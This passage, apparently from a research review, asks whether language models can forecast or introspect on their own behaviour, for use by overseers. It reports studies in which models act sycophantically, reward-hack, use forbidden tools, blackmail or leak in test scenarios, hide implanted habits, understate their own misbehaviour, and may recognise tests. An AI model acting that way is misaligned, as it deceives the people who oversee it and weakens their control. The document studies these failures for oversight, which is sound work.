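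In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked for a forecast. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had memorised a description of itself during the earlier training, its forecasts should have fitted the old behaviour better. This is probably the hardest of the results to explain without assuming that the model has some kind of inside information about itself, although 35.4% is still poor accuracy.

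### Running the answer in advance

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one below, and the last layer yields probabilities for the next word. Suppose a model is asked what the second character would be if it continued "Near the summits of Mount". The lower layers might work out the continuation, "Fuji", just as they would if the model were completing the sentence. Higher layers could then extract the "u", and the model would output only that letter.

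Self-simulation would explain why an outsider does worse, since GPT-4o works differently and would arrive at a different mountain. It would also explain how a model's forecasts could change along with its behaviour, because the simulation would run on the changed model. The researchers call the idea speculation and didn't look inside the models to check it.

Self-simulation would also be limited because all of it has to fit into the computation for a single word, while a long reply takes hundreds of such computations, each depending on the words already chosen. The models did fail on long replies. They couldn't beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer when forecasting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own response. The trained GPT-4o couldn't even predict the third word of its reply.

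The last row of the table matters more to an overseer than the other two. Changing a correct answer because a user asks "Are you sure?" is a form of sycophancy, and it is much closer to misbehaviour than the second letter of an animal's name. Llama could forecast it well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o did at least as well. Perhaps sycophancy follows patterns that anyone can learn from enough records, such as caving more on hard questions. Or perhaps the simulation is too long, because Llama would have to produce an answer, take in the objection and then answer again. In either case, an overseer with good records had nothing to gain here from asking Llama about itself. (Forecasting how often a model caves across a whole type of conversation is a separate problem, and Blandfort and Pawar distinguish it from this simulation of single prompts.)

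The training didn't carry over to wider self-knowledge either. The models showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of themselves or at sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that forecasting a one-word answer is unnecessary, because anyone who can run the model can read the answer itself.

### Is the model just its own closest relative?

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, their design and much else. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that this makes the comparison hard to interpret. If models forecast similar models more accurately, each model will predict itself best even without special access to itself, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A model's forecasts of itself should therefore be compared with those of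 a nearly identical model.

The study tested 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. It used pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. For each pair, it measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability and which one the model chose when asked directly for the better English sentence. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a model that differs only in its starting random numbers.

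Song and colleagues found that a model's answers agreed more with the probabilities of models similar to it, but agreed with its own probabilities no more than that similarity would predict. The same was true when models were asked which of two words better continued a text. Even within one model, the two measures of its preference, its answers and its probabilities, agreed only weakly.

This weakens the case for introspection less than the paper's title implies. These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues had also found little ability before training. Moreover, "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, so a model that answers it from the rules of grammar rather than its own probabilities has answered correctly. The point about near twins still stands, and the 2024 experiment doesn't address it. That may not matter much to an overseer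 who only wants a good forecast, because the agent is always available and a near twin usually isn't. But it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes the agent will reveal something about itself that a similar model couldn't.

### Forecasts without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* compares self-prediction with cross-prediction in models that have had no fine-tuning for it. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes forecasts of single words and ethical choices. In two other tasks, the model works backwards, either identifying which of five similarly worded questions led to a given response or guessing a secret word from clues that another copy of itself wrote. Models scored higher on themselves than other models scored on them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

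This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the rival models hadn't been given any records of the model they were predicting. That makes them comparable to Nisbett and Bellows's observers, not to the cross-trained GPT-4o. No single model led on all four tasks, which is some evidence against a general capacity for self-knowledge.

The dilemma task is more interesting for oversight because the model forecasts a decision it will reach only after reasoning in writing. The researchers ran each dilemma ten times with reasoning to estimate how often the model chose each option. They then compared these probabilities with two quick answers, the model's forecast of its eventual choice and its immediate choice when asked to decide. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned decision than the immediate choice was, so the model wasn't just reporting its first inclination.

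It is less clear what produced the forecast. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that asking for a forecast made the model draw on more of its input instead of concentrating on a few words. Copying this pattern into the ordinary quick answer reproduced about 24% of the difference between the quick answer and the forecast. They conjecture that the broader pattern leads the model to analyze the dilemma more carefully. If so, the request may only have made the model think harder about right and wrong, which brought its forecast closer to the answer that careful thinking usually produces. The forecast would still be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

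A further experiment suggests how a model could learn to predict its own behavior without being trained to do so. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training had included no such questions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more support for privileged access. It measures how much an explanation helps one model predict another's behaviour. In every model family tested, the predicted model's own explanations removed a larger share of the predictor's errors than explanations written by models from other families. The explanations account for an answer rather than forecast one, and the comparison was with models from other families, not near twins. Still, the explanations contained some information about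 the model that wrote them.

Recent models nevertheless make basic mistakes when predicting their next answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) showed models a prompt and an edited version of it, and asked whether the edit would change their answer. In one case, the edit added a short misleading statement to a school arithmetic problem whose correct answer is 623. With the edit, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, although both had said the edit would make no difference.

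In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a certain problem would use at least one of Python's common built-in functions, reasoning that the standard solution calls one. Only one of its five attempts used any. Like the people who cited Tide's fame, the model based its estimate on a general theory, here about how programmers usually solve the problem, and its own habit was different.

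Across 18 models, the more capable ones weren't consistently better at these questions, and on some tasks smaller models did better than the leading ones. Zeng and colleagues improved three families of open models by training them on such questions, and the models also improved somewhat on kinds of question they hadn't practised. But there was no consistent sign that the gains were specific to a model's own behaviour. The models had apparently become better at predicting how language models, including themselves, respond to prompts.

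### Forecasting a refusal

These tests all concern details or textbook answers. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) examines refusal, which clearly matters for safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Gondil asked four models to forecast whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, ranging from harmless questions to clearly dangerous ones. Each request had two paraphrases. The model answered yes or no, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then received the same request in a new conversation.

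Gondil scores the forecasts with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of discrimination from the study of perception. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model had forecast, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly forecast a refusal. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A forecaster whose "yes" is equally common in both groups gets 0. One with 95% hits and 5% false alarms gets about 3.3, and one with 60% and 40% gets about 0.5. Because it uses both rates, d′ separates the ability to tell the cases apart from a mere habit of saying yes.

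| Model | d′ | Accuracy | Accuracy at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 89.8% |

Llama's accuracy was low because it forecast refusal far too often, although it distinguished the cases it would refuse from the others about as well as the Claude models did. Trusting only its confident forecasts would not have helped an overseer, because those were right less often than its forecasts overall. That method would have worked with Sonnet 4.5, which gave top confidence to 85% of its forecasts and was right on nearly all of those.

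Forecasts were much worse on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, where d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1. GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on requests it almost always answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered.

Part of this drop is unavoidable. If a model refuses one of three versions of a request, always predicting its more common response will be right only two times in three. GPT-5.2 was right on 66% to 69% of its boundary requests, and the Claude models did a little better than two in three, at 75% to 79%. Gondil acknowledges that variable behaviour is harder to predict, but concludes that true ambiguity is rare because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with only about three trials per request, the measured rate could hardly have fallen in that range.

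A more basic problem is that the study had no other model or person forecast Sonnet 4.5's answers. Any model, and any person who has used one, would expect a request for bomb-making instructions to be refused. Sonnet 4.5 may have been 95.7% accurate because it has access to its own dispositions, or because it knows what companies train models to refuse. The study can't separate these explanations. It does show that a current model's forecast can be good enough to use on a coarse question whose consequences matter to an overseer.

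### What would count as looking inward?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The test must require privileged access, so that nobody could get the right answer from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the model has to represent something about its own representations.

A model that is about to answer "Fuji" has a first-order representation of a mountain, which it uses to do the task. To report "I'm only guessing that it's Fuji", it would need a representation about that representation. Singh and colleagues compare this to two kinds of computer program. Every program uses the values in its memory, but only some can obtain a description of those values and act on it. Accuracy alone can't show which kind of program a model resembles, because a crude rule that prints "my activations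 were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold would also be accurate.

They say that, by this standard, the result of Binder and colleagues meets the condition of privileged access but not the other condition. In self-simulation, the model does the task and identifies a feature of the result, which doesn't require it to represent the answer as its own.

This defect seems to matter less for forecasting than for the philosophy of mind. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent will open a file would be content with a reliable simulation of the agent. The condition matters more for questions that simulating the next output can't answer, such as whether the agent has a plan that it isn't going to mention. To answer that question honestly, a model would need to represent the plan as its own.

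Privileged access is the more practical test, and some published results fail it. A 2025 study by Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it read short first-person stories, some describing wrongdoing. They divided the stories into two groups according to that activity, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did this well, apparently by monitoring its own activity. Singh and colleagues matched or beat it with a simple classifier, trained on the same number of examples, that used only the words of the stories before any layer of the model had processed them. When they redrew the groups so that the labels no longer followed the stories' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

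They found the same with a 2026 study in which models judged how strongly they held a fact against a contradictory statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome. A classifier that saw only the two names, without the statement, did at least as well as the models. It may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes the same demand, using a test in which models judge whether they wrote a sentence at a high or low "temperature", the setting that controls how random their word choice is. Any reader can tell that a wild sentence was probably written at a high temperature, so a fair test compares the model with another model that sees the same prompt and sentence.

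### Evidence from injected concepts

One line of experiments avoids the problem of clues in the input by changing the model's internal activity directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this technique concept injection. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on an ordinary text. The difference is a pattern that represents something like "all caps". He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that researchers might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one.

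When a concept was injected at the best strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false alarm rate at roughly zero. The models reported the injection before it had affected any words they could have read back. Lindsey nonetheless calls the ability highly unreliable, and warns that the models may have made up any further details about what the injected thought was like.

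Another of his experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had said it. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Unlike most of the people holding the wrong photograph, the model seems to have checked the word against some trace of its earlier state.

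Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass the injection test just by detecting that something is odd. They repeated the test with open models and added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original version, often reported these trials as injections. Even when the models had a third answer option, that the text had been tampered with, they couldn't distinguish these trials from real injections. The researchers conclude that the original test doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that the models lack it. They couldn't run their version on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

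Some findings point the other way. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that a concept had been injected, while its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection that faded in the last layers. Telling the model accurately how introspection in AI might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also identify to some degree which of nine concepts had been injected, which it couldn't do from a vague sense that something was odd. If this holds more widely, a model's denial is poor evidence that it has no information, and a small change in the prompt may matter a great deal.

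The most recent review, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026), is sceptical. Shiller reran a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models and described the results as "fairly messy". Other factors, including models' trained habit of denying that they have mental states, could explain much of what had looked like introspection. He reaches no definite verdict because the most promising models are closed to outsiders, but he thinks the companies now have to show that their models are different.

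So some models probably have some access to their own internal states some of the time. This is rather indirect evidence that they can forecast their actions. A model that detects a planted concept has reported something about its present state, and inferring a later action from that state is uncertain, as it is for people.

### From one answer to a long job

In nearly all of these experiments, the model sees the exact prompt it will later answer, but an agent asked for a forecast doesn't. The agent with the login bug will respond to whatever the code contains, the output of its first test run, and error messages that don't exist yet. Simulating its own reactions would help only if it could also predict those inputs.

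Long tasks are also harder to forecast. If a single short reply is already the most a model can simulate before answering, it can't come close to simulating a job with dozens of commands. Small errors also add up. An agent that could forecast each of 30 steps with 95% accuracy would get the entire sequence right about 21% of the time, if the errors were independent. Letting the agent reason in writing before it forecasts would allow it to simulate more, but writing out a full simulation would amount to doing the job without the real files.

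Overseers seldom need to know the entire sequence. They want to know whether the agent will modify the tests, and many different sequences lead to the same answer. Similarly, forecasts of refusals were much more accurate than forecasts of second letters because the exact wording of a refusal doesn't matter. But coarse, meaningful behaviours are also easier for other models to predict. Self-prediction had its clearest advantage on arbitrary details of short replies and no advantage on sycophancy, the one behaviour in that experiment that would worry an overseer.

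Zeng and colleagues have built training questions that come closer to an agent's situation. They take a conversation of many turns, in which a model works with simulated users and tools, and change something partway through. Without seeing how the conversation went, the model must forecast the score from 1 to 10 that a judge will give the resulting behaviour for traits such as self-preservation. This requires working out how one early change would affect every later turn. Whether the agent edits the tests is a similar question, because the answer probably depends on whether its first repair works.

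## When a model says how often it would misbehave, is it describing itself?

An overseer may want to know an agent's behaviour rate, such as how often it edits the tests when it gets stuck. A model may be able to forecast its next word by partly computing its answer in advance, but a rate depends on its answers to many different prompts. In September 2026 Blandfort and Pawar asked models for such rates and compared their forecasts with measured behaviour. The forecasts were weak predictors of that behaviour, no better than the same models' answers about AI agents in general.

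### Measuring a habit one situation at a time

In the sycophancy test, for example, each exam subject is a condition. The test uses 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After the model answers, the user insists that a different option is correct. Suppose a model gives up 2 of its 16 correct answers in biology and 9 of its 15 in law. Its behaviour rates are about 13% and 60%, so a good forecaster would predict a much higher rate for law than for biology.

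The researchers described this situation to Llama 3.3 70B, one subject at a time, and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would switch to the user's answer. It answered 0% for every subject. Even if that had been roughly right on average, it would not have shown an overseer on which subjects the model was most likely to switch.

Four of the other evaluations also use short exchanges. They measure exam accuracy, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, and reward hacking, which here means picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. The remaining four test the model as an agent. In PropensityBench, an agent under increasing pressure has both a safe tool and an equally effective forbidden one. In two others, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and customers demand things that company policy forbids. In the last, the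 agent has a chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

The researchers tested twelve model entries: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with step-by-step reasoning switched off and again with a little reasoning. They compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. They chose the best wording for each on one set of conditions, wrote down thirteen expected results, and then scored everything once on held-out conditions. Nine of the expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

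The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that chance variation in the measured rates allows. The researchers estimated it by simulating two measurements of the same rates and taking the square root of the correlation between them. If the two sets correlate at 0.81, a perfect forecast can be expected to reach only 0.9. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, because chance variation would have hidden how well the model could predict its own behavior.

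They also needed to know how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If all models cave in law and stand firm in biology, a forecaster can do well without knowing anything about the model in question. The researchers therefore averaged the other models' measured rates in each condition and used that average as a prediction. If it correlates r with a model's rates and the noise ceiling is c, then the share of reliable variation specific to that model is roughly

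1 − (r/c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is about 56%. It was only about 4% for exam accuracy, since models largely agree on which subjects are hard, but it reached about 97% on the airline tasks. Poor self-prediction of exam accuracy would therefore prove little, whereas on the airline tasks the models differed a great deal and had something of their own to report. (The share is an upper limit, since a model might have stable quirks that it could never describe.)

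### Taking the model out of the question

The most important control was the generic-agent question, which gave the model the same information but asked about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's self-prediction draws on self-knowledge, it should predict the model's behavior more accurately than its answer to the generic question does.

| What the forecaster had | Whose behaviour the answer described | Correlation with the model's measured rates |
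|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates | That model, as judged by an outside analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
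| The exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |
| No question asked | Other models, as measured (averaged) | +0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. When the exact items were shown, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval puts the advantage of the self-question at 0.03 at most. The outside analyst, an older model called Claude Sonnet 4, used another model's record better than that model did.

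PropensityBench gives the clearest example. When asked about themselves, all the models gave practically the same answer, that they would never use the forbidden tool. On the held-out tasks, GPT-5.5 never used it, but several other models did. An overseer couldn't have told from the answers alone which predictions were accurate.

The +0.35 means that other models' averaged statements about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own statements did, but the average had an advantage over any single model's answers because averaging cancels out some of the individual errors. A fairer test compares how well one model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit other models' behaviour. The models' answers correlated +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of only 0.02. On the first set of conditions, the self-advantage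 seemed concentrated in PropensityBench and exam accuracy, but that pattern disappeared on the held-out set.

In another experiment, the researchers showed models the exam questions and asked them to predict how other, named models would do. The predictions matched the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Presumably a model that reads a chemistry question starts to work it out, and how hard it finds the question affects its forecast for any model. This gives the model a kind of inside information and resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. But the model doesn't use that information as knowledge about itself, since it also applies it to other models.

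The forecasts may contain a little information specific to the model. After the researchers removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, forecasts based on the exact test items still correlated +0.12 with the remaining behaviour, mostly because of the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. Some of that correlation may come from careful reading of the items, so it is an upper estimate of self-knowledge.

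The best predictor is the measured behaviour of other models, but an overseer can use it only for situations in which those models have already been tested. The generic-agent question doesn't have this limitation, though a correlation of 0.16 or 0.28 is not much to rely on.

### A better opinion of oneself

Models predicted less misbehaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high score is to their credit, they rated themselves higher than agents in general, so they weren't simply choosing lower numbers whenever the question was about them. People show the same self-favouring bias when they forecast their own good deeds.

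The table shows the average error of each forecast, in percentage points, when the models had only a description of the situation. A negative number means the forecast was too low.

| Evaluation | Forecast for the model itself | Forecast for agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
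| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic-agent question partly because it is less biased, and in five of these six rows it is. But its answers were still far too optimistic on PropensityBench, and they were far too pessimistic on reward hacking, where the self-prediction was nearly right. Across all nine evaluations, ignoring the direction of the errors, the answers to the two questions were about equally far off, by 27 points for agents in general and 25 for the model itself. So an overseer can't treat the generic answer as a corrected version of the self-prediction. The two also rank the situations differently, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't turn one into the other.

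The replies suggest that the difference arises because a model asked what it would do tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer exactly 0, whereas the same model asked about assistants in general estimates a frequency. In one version of the experiment, 72% of individual answers were exactly 0 when the model was asked about itself, compared with 49% when the question differed only in whom it asked about.

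The models predicted less misconduct when the question spelled it out. A Gemini model predicted on average that it would reward-hack 75% of the time when the test's description didn't say outright what it measured, but 0% when the description called the behavior picking the wrong answer for points. A DeepSeek model's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. This complicates the advice from research on human attitudes to ask about a specific act in specific circumstances, because the more exactly a question describes misconduct, the more a model may respond with a statement of principle instead of a forecast.

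### Do they not know, or not say?

A model might deny that it would misbehave even if it can predict that it would. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique that pollsters use for embarrassing topics. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in. Comparing its answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives a forecast of how often it would engage in that behaviour, without requiring it to admit to it directly. On the four evaluations where the researchers tried this, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour.

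Asking models which of two situations they were more likely to act in, instead of asking for rates, raised the average correlation from +0.04 to +0.22. It helped most where models had answered direct questions with flat denials. Models therefore have some idea of which situations are riskier, but this may well be knowledge about AI assistants in general, because the generic-agent question also brings out some of it.

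Asking in slang occasionally made forecasts more informative too. One model stopped giving blanket denials on PropensityBench when researchers phrased the question in slang and told it that models do this sort of thing all the time. Its forecasts then correlated about 0.47 with its behaviour. The other models responded to the same wording with flat denials or noise. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, since both can produce the same answers.

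### Larger models and longer tasks

The more capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, their self-predictions from a description were 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. That interval is wider than the researchers expected and doesn't rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to describe themselves somewhat better (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, and more might help, although where low-effort reasoning improved a model's forecasts about itself, it also improved its answers about agents in general.

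The evidence is weakest for long agent tasks, which matter most to an overseer. Even when a model saw the exact items, it saw only the start of a long task. It knew the customer's first message and the available tools, but not how the conversation would develop. Its errors may therefore show how hard it is to forecast a long interaction rather than a lack of self-knowledge. The blackmail scenarios are an exception, because the models could read all the instructions and e-mails and still put their chance of misbehaving at nearly 0% in every case.

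Several of the most capable models also never misbehaved on some of the agent evaluations, so the researchers had to exclude those cases because there were no differences between conditions to predict. These models may be safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, which the researchers couldn't check. Either way, the study provides little evidence about how well the safest models can predict their rare failures. Some of the remaining correlations are based on as few as seven conditions, so they are informative only when averaged.

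(The researchers also trained models on records of their own behaviour, which helped only narrowly and changed the behaviour itself.)

### Habits that nobody described to the model

Models can sometimes report their own habits even when those habits contradict a theory about AI assistants, which suggests they don't only repeat such a theory. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of a habit, without any description of it, and then asking the models about themselves.

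Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. They trained one model to gamble, for instance by taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and another to write code with security holes. They trained a third to play a game in which it had to get a person to say a secret word without using the word itself or letting the person guess its goal.

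The models then answered short questions about their habits. The gambling model was asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and the coding model whether it wrote secure or insecure code. The game-playing model had to pick from a list the word it wanted the user to say, among other questions. After very little retraining, confined to one layer of the network, the gambling model described its habit correctly in 100% of answers and the coding model in 85%. The game-playing model did so in 66% of answers when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

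General knowledge about AI can't easily explain these answers, because anyone would expect a coding assistant to say that its code is secure. The admissions also seem mostly specific to each habit rather than signs of a general readiness to confess. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that reproduced each habit's effect, and adding one to an unmodified model made it describe itself the way the trained model did. When they added the gambling pattern, the model admitted to writing insecure code at most 22% of the time.

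A model can describe its own behaviour correctly without having learned anything about itself. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such experiments the fine-tuning essentially adds one constant pattern to the model's activity, which pushes it towards a general concept such as risk. A model with that push will choose the gamble, and it will also answer "risk" when asked to choose between the words "risk" and "safety". The answer is true, but only because the same change causes both the answer and the behaviour. Asking the model about AI agents in general would be a good check. If it said that they love risk too, its self-description would be weaker evidence that it knows about itself.

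The same ambiguity affects a study by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models give harmful and abusive replies on other subjects, and then retrained them on the correct answers. They did the same with insecure and then secure code. Across all 15 versions, including the originals, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness tracked the measured harm (rank correlation 0.79).

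On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on false trivia averaged 0.71 for measured harm and rated themselves 0.62. After the corrective training, their self-rating fell to 0.14, but the measured harm fell only to 0.43. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, since the largest one returned almost to normal. An overseer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have concluded too early that the corrective training had worked.

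The harm score also counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so it measures how bad a model's replies can get, not how often they are bad. A model that has turned malicious may call itself evil because malicious characters say such things. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the self-ratings could be a learned behaviour of this kind. The self-ratings could still serve as a warning, as long as the model isn't trying to hide anything.

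### Helping a model to report

When researchers implant less blatant habits in models, or train models to keep quiet about them, the models rarely describe those habits when asked. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models of three sizes described implanted habits. The rate was under 10% at every size and did not improve in the larger models.

Their remedy is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train once and can then attach to many versions of the same model. They implanted known habits in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own habits. In the largest of the three sizes, the adapter raised the rate of correct reports to 77% for copies that weren't used in training.

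A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have worrying habits and not to disclose them. With ten guesses per model, an automated investigator identified 59% of the habits using the adapter and 53% using the next-best tool. Another model had learned to exploit the scoring system used in its training. It reported 2 of 52 such behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but never stated the aim that connected them.

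The adapter was much less successful at reporting habits that the model already had before the researchers made the copies and the adapter. It reported two such habits in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same habits later. An ordinary agent's tendencies are more like the habits that were already there, because they come from the training that produced the model and not from a recent, isolated change. The adapter also reported habits that the model did not have, most of all when the researchers applied it to the original model.

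In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model they investigate. They record the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning examples and on neutral text, and use the difference to represent what the model has learned. Then they train the adapter to keep that pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself, such as whether there is anything unusual about how it responds. The training also keeps the model describing the learned behavior in plain English, because a model that had learned to switch to French might otherwise just answer in French.

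They tested this on seven models with implanted habits and one control model without any. One model lied in answer to trivia questions, and another slipped poisonous ingredients into fish recipes. Their adapter had an average hit rate of 0.66, against 0.39 for the adapter of Shenoy and colleagues. The older adapter was also erratic, always finding a habit of inserting French phrases but never one of switching to French entirely.

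The hit rate of 0.66 overstates how reliable individual answers were, because the researchers asked the model each of 100 questions five times and counted a hit if any of the five answers was right. If each answer had an independent one-in-five chance of being right, the hit rate would be about 67%. Of all the answers, 29% named a habit that the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the older adapter. An investigator who didn't already know the truth would have to sort the right reports from the wrong ones.

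The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned and not just what was in its training data. The researchers took copies of the French-switching model from five points in its training and made an adapter for each. While the model still mostly ignored the trigger meant to make it switch, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report. Once it responded to the trigger reliably, more than half of them produced one.

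However, the researchers can't do this just by asking the agent a question. They need the fine-tuning data and access to the model's internal activity, and they deliberately strengthen the pattern they want the model to talk about, so the result is closer to an examination of the model than to a forecast by it.

### What a model does and when it does it

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure different things. "Do you prefer risk or safety?" has one answer for the whole model, while Blandfort and Pawar ask in which situations a tendency is stronger. Their correlations don't measure the tendency's overall level, so a model that gives in easily and answers 60% for every subject could be right on average and still score zero.

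It is less clear whether ordinary models can predict even their overall level of misbehavior. The researchers report that a model's self-predictions are too low by almost exactly the same amount as other models' self-predictions would be if substituted for them. They take this to mean that the predicted level isn't specific to the model either. But they average the error over all the models, and both averages contain the same self-predictions, so the averages would nearly match even if every model predicted its own level perfectly. The identical denials on PropensityBench are better evidence that the predicted level is generic, because the models did behave differently there.

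The strength of the habit also matters. Fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of similar examples can leave one strong, consistent change in a model, and the French-switching experiment suggests that a model reports a habit only after learning it well. An ordinary agent that edits tests in 3% of jobs may have no such distinct habit to report. Even a strong habit may not be reported correctly. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that self-reports get worse when a habit appears only after a narrow trigger, and their lying, poisoning and German-history models never reported the habit correctly without an adapter.

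Both kinds of study find that models are bad at reporting the conditions under which they do something. Even with an adapter, models that correctly named their habit often gave a false trigger, such as switching languages when a user greeted them in Spanish. The low correlations in the September study are the same kind of failure, because a model has to identify the subjects on which it gives in or the pressures under which it lies. An agent might therefore be able to tell an overseer that it sometimes edits tests, if the habit is strong and it hasn't been trained to deny it. It is much less likely to be able to report that it does so mainly after its second failed repair, which the overseer would need to know to decide which jobs to watch.

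## Do a model's stated intentions match what it later does?

An overseer who can't get an agent to estimate reliably how often it will do something might instead ask what it intends to do, for example "If your first repair fails, will you edit the tests?" Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody should trust the answer without evidence. They consider two reasons why it might be accurate. The model could forecast what it would do, or the description could put the model in the same internal state as the real situation would, so that the answer is already a sample of the behaviour. They think the second is unlikely, partly because recent models can often tell a test from real use.

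### What such a forecast requires

To forecast its own behaviour, a model would have to simulate the situation, have an accurate picture of itself, and combine the two. Ordinary training rewards none of this. The text a model first learns from can't contain records of its behaviour, because the model doesn't exist yet. Later training rewards good answers and completed tasks, whether or not the model could have predicted them. Unlike people, models also don't normally remember what they did in the past.

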